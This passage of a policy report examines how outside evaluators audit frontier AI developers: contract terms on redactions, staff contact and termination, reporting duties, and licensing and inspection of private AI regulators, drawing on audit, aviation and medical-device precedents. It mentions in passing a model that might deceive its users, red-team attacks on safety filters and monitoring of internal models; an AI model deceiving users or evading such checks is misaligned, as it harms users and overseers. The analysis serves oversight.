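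Apollo's terms are fairly protective. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But unfavourable facts about a company are usually confidential too. If the promised two weeks of attacks on the filters had lasted only four days, the developer could ask to remove that fact to protect details of its security testing, and nobody could easily prove that it was avoiding embarrassment.

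Somebody therefore has to settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go straight to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete report without redactions, so managers can't hide a finding from it. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. A stronger contract would name an outside arbitrator. It would also copy the freedom of information rule that US agencies must mark where they deleted text from a released document and name the legal exemption they relied on.

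Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and no arbitrator could fix that restriction. If it found that such a model deceives its users, it couldn't tell the public. This is a large gap, since Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use.

The table compares the main agreements of 2026. The entries for the OpenAI pilots describe plans, since the assessors have not yet reported.

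| Agreement | What the evaluator may examine | What the developer may keep from readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR and four developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, and information on how they use and monitor AI | Non-public information that a company doesn't approve for release; a company could also withdraw without public notice |
| METR at OpenAI, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, on seven questions | Confidential information, and all but thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning |
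| METR at Anthropic, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Any passage, or the whole review |
| METR at Anthropic, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews about the pace of research | Any non-public information, but METR may disclose that redactions mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Confidential information, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
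| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and old transcripts | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, first assessment | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Confidential information |

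In its principles, OpenAI also asks evaluators to give it time to fix a problem before they publish. A delay makes sense for a working attack on the filters, since publishing it at once could help someone build a weapon. The contract should set the length of the delay, or the developer could extend it indefinitely. Google's security researchers at Project Zero normally give software makers 90 days and then publish even if the flaw remains. Ninety days would be too long for a model due out in three weeks, so the evaluator should be free to announce immediately that it has found a serious weakness, without describing how to exploit it.

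### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the attacks on the filters stopped after four days. If Apollo found computer logs that confirmed this, it could publish the claim without OpenAI's agreement. If it didn't have access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. OpenAI might agree, correct a misunderstanding or refuse. If OpenAI refused, the public would learn only that Apollo had heard something it couldn't report, and which conclusion this affected.

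The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong about work outside their own team and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. Financial auditors also check what employees tell them against other evidence. But asking for an attestation reveals to the company that somebody has talked, and if only three engineers knew about the four days, the company could easily guess who.

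The rules on who may talk to evaluators make this worse. NPR reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for a worried employee the evaluator has never heard of.

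### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

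Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied telling a news outlet about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

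OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publicly link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, and it has not disclosed the specific violations.

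The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Wang's account suggests that OpenAI did not have the same complaint against all three, so at least one dismissal may have had nothing to do with METR. An employer can also have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI appointed METR again six weeks later, so the first did not happen. The narrow November agreements are consistent with the second fear, but OpenAI could have had other reasons for them. Korbak thinks the company is quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

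Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have to wonder which conversations with an evaluator are safe. A better contract would have helped both sides by naming the people and channels through which staff may share information, requiring a record of what they share, and treating anything sent that way as authorised. The company could then prove that an employee had gone outside those channels, but could not later call a conversation misconduct if the employee had followed the rules. The company should also have to give written reasons to the evaluator and a board committee before disciplining anyone over contact with an evaluator.

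A California statute that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The statute does not list outside evaluators among these recipients, so the contract has to protect staff who talk to them.

### Reporting to the authorities

An evaluator might find two days before release that the filters don't work, tell the board's committee, and see the company go ahead anyway. If the evaluator has promised confidentiality and the contract makes no exception for warning the government, doing so may be a breach.

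US financial auditors have had a way out of this position since 1995. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must first tell the company's management and its audit committee. If they don't deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. Investors can't sue the auditor over what that report contains.

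An AI contract could copy this sequence and name CAISI as the recipient. CAISI can't block a release, but officials could warn hospitals and other agencies, or put pressure on the developer. The contract should define narrowly what evaluators must report, for example evidence that a model about to be released gives real help with a biological weapon. If they had to report every disagreement, developers would have another reason to keep them out. A right to report would help, but a duty is safer, since an evaluator with a choice might stay quiet to keep its access.

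### Who may end the arrangement

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail but did not say who may end the pilot. The power to dismiss an evaluator can weaken every other clause in the contract. For example, an evaluator with the right to publish may hesitate to use it if the developer can dismiss them the next day.

Developers need some power to end access. An evaluator could leak secrets or break security rules, and a developer can't be expected to wait for a hearing while someone copies its models. The contract could let the developer suspend one person's access immediately for a specific breach, while the rest of the team continues working. Ending the whole assessment should require the board committee's approval, a written reason and several weeks' notice. The evaluator should keep its right to publish what it has already found.

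Public notice is the most important protection. When a US public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the old auditor from roughly the past two years. It must also publicly file a letter from the old auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still dismiss a strict auditor, but these disclosures make the dismissal look suspicious. METR's exercise with four developers in early 2026 had no such rule.

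### The agreements and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements whose terms are now scattered across blog posts and news reports.

The OpenAI pilots look best on transparency. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce can disclose refusals and any redactions that mattered. The pilots are weaker on access, because OpenAI decides what counts as relevant. Their independence is mixed. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own text, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. A developer has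 a fair claim to check who enters its building, but a much weaker one to decide whether its own assessor is impartial.

Goodfire is the hardest candidate to regard as independent. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but an evaluator that its client might buy has an obvious reason to please that client. A contract should forbid acquisition talks, as well as job negotiations, during an assessment and for at least a year afterwards.

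METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wider access than any of the OpenAI pilots. The agreement is less impressive on transparency, because Anthropic redacted so much of the best evidence. When a restriction is documented under AEF-1, readers learn that it exists but still can't see what was withheld.

### When to discount a favourable report

Readers should worry most about a missing clause if its absence would let an unsafe developer get the same favourable report as a safe one. The worst case is a secret right to veto publication, because the developer can then discard bad reports without the public seeing them, as it can by shopping for an auditor. If the developer could have suppressed a report and nobody announced the assessment beforehand, readers should give the report very little weight.

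The next most serious omission is the right to disclose refusals and redactions. Without it, readers should assume that the evaluator saw only what the report describes. They should be just as cautious if the developer picked all the records and employees. Such a report may be accurate about that material, but it can't rule out deliberate concealment, however skilled the evaluator is. It therefore belongs near the bottom of the AAL scale.

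If the developer can end the arrangement without giving reasons, readers should discount a clear result that others can check only slightly, but a close judgement in the developer's favour much more, because fear of dismissal would most easily affect its wording. The lack of a duty to warn the authorities is less of a reason to doubt a favourable report, though it is a good reason not to rely on the evaluator in an emergency.

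Some restrictions protect the public and give readers no reason to discount a report, provided that the evaluator can disclose them. These include a fixed delay for repairs, security checks on staff and the removal of working attack methods. Transluce, however, is barred from reporting on internal-only models. If its report early next year is favourable, readers can treat it as evidence about OpenAI's tests of released models, but they should not become more confident about the models that OpenAI keeps for itself.

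## Licensing and inspecting the private regulator

A contract can protect a careful regulator from a developer that wants a favourable report, but it does little about a careless regulator. A developer that gets a pass it doesn't deserve has no reason to complain, and people reading the report can't tell that anything is wrong. Somebody outside the contract therefore has to be able to re-examine the regulator's work. In most industries that is a public authority, or a body that a public authority supervises.

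### From application to loss of licence

The authority can exclude a bad regulator most easily before it has any clients. An organisation that wanted to judge the filters in the running example would name its experts, explain its methods, disclose its funders and take a practical test on a model with known weaknesses.

Accreditation can cover part of this step. Bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain assess laboratories and certifiers against international standards. Their assessors read an applicant's procedures, question its staff, watch it carry out an audit and return regularly. These assessors are good at checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures and prevents its sales staff from influencing its findings. But they need a published standard to assess against, and frontier AI testing doesn't have one yet. Accreditation is also often voluntary, whereas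 a licensing law makes it illegal to do the work without a licence.

After the licensed regulator has reported, inspectors pick some of its finished audits, read the raw test records and repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the records contain a successful attack on the filters that the report leaves out, the regulator has hidden something. It has been careless if the inspectors get through the filters in a day with a well-known method it never tried.

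The authority needs penalties of varying severity. For a careless audit, it might make the regulator repeat the work at its own expense. For a worse one, it could fine the regulator, ban the person who signed the report or bar the regulator from taking new clients. The law can also let victims sue.

Revoking a private regulator's licence is the last resort. The law would require every developer to have a regulator, so the clients of a regulator that lost its licence would immediately need a new one. An authority that hasn't planned for this will hesitate to use its most serious penalty.

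### The deterrence condition

Penalties deter a regulator from being lenient if

(chance of being caught) × (loss if caught) > (gain from leniency)

Suppose a regulator would gain $1 million by passing filters it knows are broken, because the developer would reward it with more work. If the authority caught the regulator, it would lose its licence and $5 million of future fees. The chance of being caught must then exceed 20 percent for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

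That chance is harder to reach than it looks, because several things have to happen before the regulator loses its licence. Suppose inspectors reopen half of all audits, recognise leniency in 60 percent of the lenient ones they reopen, and persuade the authority to revoke the licence in half of those cases. The chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent. The regulator's expected loss is $750,000 and its gain is $1 million, so leniency is still profitable. Reopening every audit would double the chance to 30 percent and the expected loss to $1.5 million, which would make leniency unprofitable.

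The $5 million is probably too high as well, since a regulator that loses its fees also stops paying for the work. If staff and computers cost 80 percent of its fees, it would lose only $1 million of profit, which would only cancel the gain even if it were certain to be caught. Fines can make up the difference if the regulator has the money to pay them.

The authority can also reduce what the regulator gains by pleasing the developer. If the authority chose the regulator by lottery and paid it from a levy, that gain might be only $100,000, and a 2 percent chance of losing $5 million would be enough to offset it. These changes would probably cost less than hiring more inspectors.

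Most auditors don't make this calculation, and many would be honest without any threat. But the authority can't tell in advance which ones would, so it should set penalties that would deter the least scrupulous organisation it licenses.

### The PCAOB and the auditors of public companies

Before 2002, US accounting firms reviewed one another's work. A few weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte completed a review of Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report. Congress replaced this system for public companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which is overseen by the SEC. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US public company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. It can fine a firm, bar individual accountants or cancel a registration.

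Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, still find problems in many audits. In the most serious cases, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share of inspected audits with this failing rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest US firms, it fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024. These figures probably overstate how common the failing is across all audits, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. The failing also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

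High deficiency rates can't show whether inspection helps, since audits might have been worse without it. A better test is possible because some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with similar companies whose auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

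Registration and inspection also seem to have driven out some bad auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2001 and 2008, and that they had generally done worse work than those that stayed. Investors noticed a change too. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements once their auditors came under inspection.

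The published reports may do less good than the inspections. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies didn't seem to use the reports when choosing an auditor. One likely reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An authority for AI could copy the inspections but publish more of the findings.

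Inspected firms have also cheated. From 2015 to 2017, former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired, and a current one who wanted a job there, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million. Leaks like this undermine the deterrence condition, because an auditor that knows which audits will be inspected can be as lenient as it likes in the others. Inspectors should therefore face the same limits on joining the AI regulators they inspect as auditors face on joining their clients.

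KPMG kept its registration. Governments are reluctant to close a very large audit firm because so few exist. In 2005 the Justice Department declined to prosecute KPMG over illegal tax shelters after the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. Officials feared that a conviction would destroy the firm and leave only three large ones. A government that had licensed two or three AI regulators would face the same pressure.

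The PCAOB examines only 50 or 60 audits a year at each of the largest firms, out of many hundreds. With so few frontier developers, an AI authority could reopen every audit, which would also make a leaked list of audits chosen for inspection useless.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. That year the FAA let Boeing start choosing the employees and managing their work. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked under this arrangement, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

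The FAA also delegated more as work on the 737 MAX went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but several of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in MCAS, a delay that Boeing's own analysis treated as potentially catastrophic. House investigators later found that some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew of the test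 but did not tell the agency. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The penalties for misusing the arrangement were far too small to deter Boeing. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so avoiding that requirement was worth $150 million to Boeing. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $6.6 million, partly over allegations that managers had pressured employees who represented the agency. Even if Boeing had known it would pay this, it would have lost less than 5 percent of what it stood to gain. A much larger penalty, the $2.5 billion that settled a criminal fraud charge, came only after the crashes.

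The FAA couldn't credibly threaten to cancel the arrangement either, because it didn't have the staff to take the work back. A government that licensed AI regulators but kept no testers of its own would be in the same position.

Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and assign each one an FAA adviser. The law forbids managers to interfere with these employees, and manufacturers must disclose important safety information to the FAA. The agency must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a new and critical feature. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS quite directly, but they haven't removed employees' fear of retaliation. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing's structure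 still made such retaliation possible.

A private AI regulator would be more independent of the developer than Boeing's employees were of Boeing, because the developer wouldn't control its staff's promotions. An evaluator embedded at the developer is less independent, so it should have a named contact at the public authority whom it can call without telling the developer.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

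Europe's system for medical devices is closer to a licensed market for AI. National governments approve private organisations called notified bodies, and a manufacturer picks one and pays it to check a device before sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, from 1997. For much of the following decade, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone listed in the documents it showed TÜV. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

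TÜV checked PIP's design documents and its quality control system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before TÜV arrived. TÜV never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

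The women's attempts to hold TÜV responsible produced contradictory rulings. In 2017 the EU's highest court decided, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate properly only once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In 2020 the German court ruled, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

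A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, in a case involving more than 2,000 women, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV said throughout that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

Liability this slow is a weak deterrent. At 5 percent interest, a $5 million loss 20 years from now is worth about $1.9 million today, so in the earlier example the chance of being caught would have to exceed 53 percent, instead of 20, for the deterrent to work. The *Schmitt* ruling also shows why a licence should list minimum checks. If the law doesn't require a regulator to test the filters that customers actually get, the regulator may be able to skip the test and still say that it did its job.

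The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Experts from other countries and the European Commission help assess each notified body, so a lenient national authority can't approve one alone. But the stricter entry requirements caused a shortage of notified bodies. More than 50 had worked under the old rules, and only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021. The EU later gave many manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly to keep useful devices on the market.

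A shortage would be worse in AI, where there are only a few possible regulators. The authority could avoid one by granting provisional licences for narrow tasks, such as testing biological filters. It could then inspect every audit by a provisional licensee.

### Who would license, and how a licence would be lost

Most US state proposals are for voluntary schemes. A state authority licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a company that passes their checks gets some legal protection or a mark it can advertise. California's SB 813 would have put the attorney general in charge, with the power to revoke a licence if an IVO submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025, but Connecticut has since passed a law for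 a pilot.

States can also require outside checks without licensing anyone. Illinois passed a law in May 2026 that requires annual third-party audits. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) describes a stricter proposal for evaluations every four months, which Google and OpenAI opposed. The bill was before a conference committee in early September.

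In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire IVOs, which the director of CAISI would license and oversee, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of the draft into a separate bill.

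That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed of the proposals. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, with advice from expert panels. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill would require developers to hire an IVO if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds.

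The bill deals well with several of the failures at Boeing and PIP. At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold it. The IVO would have to describe any limits on its access. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one, which would allow the repeat checks required by the deterrence condition. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

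An IVO would have to lose its licence for any of six reasons:

- its plan was misleading
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work
- it lost its independence
- its methods became obsolete
- it broke its duties under the Act
- a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report what it finds, but it may also lead it to recommend repairs for every weakness it can imagine. A developer with 200 recommendations may struggle to tell which ones matter.

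The weak point is that an IVO would have little to lose except its licence. The section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury it caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was negligent, as the Paris court found TÜV to be, would owe them nothing. Some protection is reasonable because unlimited liability could deter auditors, but Congress could allow claims for gross negligence up to a fixed limit. A limit of $5 million would double the loss in the earlier example and cut the necessary chance of being caught to 10 percent.

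Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would not license evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, they would certify their own fitness, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

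The deterrence condition supports Bullock, because an evaluator without a licence could lose little except its reputation. Anthropic would also gain from the weak rules, since its own evaluators would work under them. The company has accepted some of the criticism. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, as saying that a revised bill would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That could let a state require a licence even if the federal government did not.

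| Proposal | Who licenses | Who may apply | How a licence is lost | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State IVO schemes | A state authority, such as the attorney general in California's SB 813 | Organisations independent of AI companies | Under SB 813: a misleading or neglected plan, lost independence, obsolete methods or serious harm from a certified model | SB 813 stalled in 2025; Connecticut's pilot is law |
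| Great American AI Act | The director of CAISI | Organisations that want to audit large developers as IVOs | The director of CAISI oversees licensees | Discussion draft of June 2026; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Organisations with an adequate plan, qualified staff and proof of independence | Six grounds that require revocation | Introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925; in a House committee in September |
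| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators register with the Commerce Department | Evaluators that certify themselves | There is no licence to lose | Shared with a few congressional offices; Anthropic plans revisions |

Another problem with the FRONTIER Act is that developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Meanwhile, states could not impose new auditing or verification duties on developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would be safer to let states act until there were enough licensed IVOs for the federal system to work.

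### Whether a government knows enough to supervise

All the licensing schemes face the objection that a government that can't judge whether a frontier model is safe also can't judge whether a private regulator has assessed it correctly. Supporters reply that checking results is easier than doing the work. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

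This reply works for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as car crashes, but not for catastrophes. If a careless regulator's client has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful regulator's client has a 0.1 percent chance, the careless regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster in ten years. Even the fraud at PIP, whose implants ruptured often enough for surgeons to notice, lasted for years.

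Evidence of bad results doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

The government can, however, test a regulator by planting weaknesses in a test model. Suppose it plants ten and fails any regulator that misses three or more. A good regulator with a 10 percent chance of missing each weakness would fail about 7 percent of the time, and a poor one with a 50 percent chance of missing each would pass about 5 percent of the time. The government needs enough skill to plant realistic weaknesses, but it doesn't have to find unknown ones. The test measures skill but can't detect leniency, because a regulator that knows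 the government is watching will report everything it finds. To detect leniency, inspectors have to compare the regulator's old reports with the raw records.

That work takes experts, but not very many. The five or so largest developers would produce at least ten IVO reports a year under the FRONTIER Act. If reopening each one took five people ten weeks, ten reports would take 500 person-weeks, or about 11 people working full time for a year. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff is already several times larger, so a government that wants this many experts can hire them. Supervisors do need the same kind of expertise as the regulators, as the objection says, but they need less of it.

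The inspectors also need to keep their expertise. Engineers at an agency that only reviews tests run by others will gradually lose their understanding of how the tests work, and the best of them may leave for more interesting jobs. The inspectors should therefore run some tests themselves every year, which would also give the government some testing experience to build on if it had to take over from a regulator that had lost its licence.

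The government could instead pay CAISI to run all the tests. Hadfield replies in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that good enough tests don't exist yet, and again relies on a licensed market to attract the investment to develop them. That market is still small, and Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports weak demand from industry and hesitant investors. A compulsory system would increase demand, but it would produce good regulators only if the authority could recognise them.

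The inspectors also need a definite standard. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable safety as safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could apply this to the filters in the running example and disagree completely, because one expects more benefit from the model's medical uses. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares the similar wording in the earlier draft with the rules on financial controls that followed Enron, and warns that such checks gradually become box-ticking unless the standard has a minimum. The Under Secretary could set a minimum for each major risk. For biological filters, it might be that a skilled team must fail to get through them in two weeks. Inspectors could then check whether an IVO had applied that minimum.

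Whether this licensing and inspection happens may depend on funding. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and given it special powers to hire technical experts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions neither a budget nor hiring powers for the new Under Secretary's office. Developers would pay fees, but the bill ties those fees to the cost of registering developers. Eleven inspectors at $1 million each would cost $11 million a year, which is a small sum for Congress.

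The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees on public companies, so it doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress for funding. The House of Representatives still voted in 2025 to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. It survived only because the measure broke the Senate's rules for budget bills.

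## Arrangements that reduce reliance on any one person or organisation

The House vote to abolish the PCAOB shows how quickly a country could lose its inspectors. If the government relied on them alone, nobody would then be checking the auditors. It is safer to assume that any one person or organisation may be biased, mistaken or gone, and to arrange the work to limit the resulting damage. For example, if auditors are assigned by lottery, nobody has to trust the developer to choose one.

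### Separate bodies to set standards and to test

An organisation that writes a standard and also sells tests against it can attract clients by making the standard easy to meet. US financial auditing avoids this by dividing the work, as the policy analyst Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. A private nonprofit writes the accounting principles, private firms check companies' accounts against them, and the SEC oversees the system. This prevents auditors from changing the rules to please a client, though they can still misapply them.

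Ball wants private bodies to verify developers' safety claims under federal oversight, but warns that the industry could capture these bodies or that the checks could become box-ticking. Ball also discloses ties to three organisations that might benefit: Fathom, AIUC and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works.

AIUC writes a standard, certifies products against it and sells insurance, a combination that separating the roles would prevent. The accord divides the work even less. Each company will set its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor, as Stan reports, and its own board will review the auditor's reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described this as "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But a weak standard would undermine every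 layer. If a developer's standard required its filters to block only a list of known attacks, the auditor could truthfully report that the filters met it, and the board could accept the report in good faith.

Separating standard-setting from testing has a drawback, because people who never run tests may write standards that nobody can test. The testers should therefore advise the standard-setter but not have a vote.

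### Several auditors on one question

Suppose three auditors attack the filters in the running example, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous weakness. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases something blinds all three at once, and that otherwise their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss the weakness is then

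0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 0.124, or 12.4 percent

Hiring two more auditors would reduce this only to 10.2 percent, because the shared cause would affect them too. Keeping the original three and halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 7.6 percent. Once there are three auditors, making them less alike therefore helps more than hiring others.

Nobody has measured how often AI auditors fail together, so the 10 percent is only an illustration, but evidence from software suggests that the problem is real. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, partly because different programmers went wrong on the same difficult parts of the task.

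AI auditors who use the same methods could miss the same failures. Speakers at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 said that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns. Three auditors who all held short conversations would all miss those failures. They might also use the same AI model to read their transcripts, and all inherit its mistakes. The body that hires them could reduce both risks by requiring them to use different methods. One team could hold very long conversations with the model being audited, another could study its internal workings, and each could use a different company's model to read the results.

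A common funder or social circle would affect what the auditors report as well as what they find. Coefficient Giving supports several organisations in this field, and their staff often know one another. Even if Coefficient Giving asked for nothing, all three auditors might hesitate to publish a finding they expected it to dislike. At least one auditor should therefore have a different source of income and few friends among the others.

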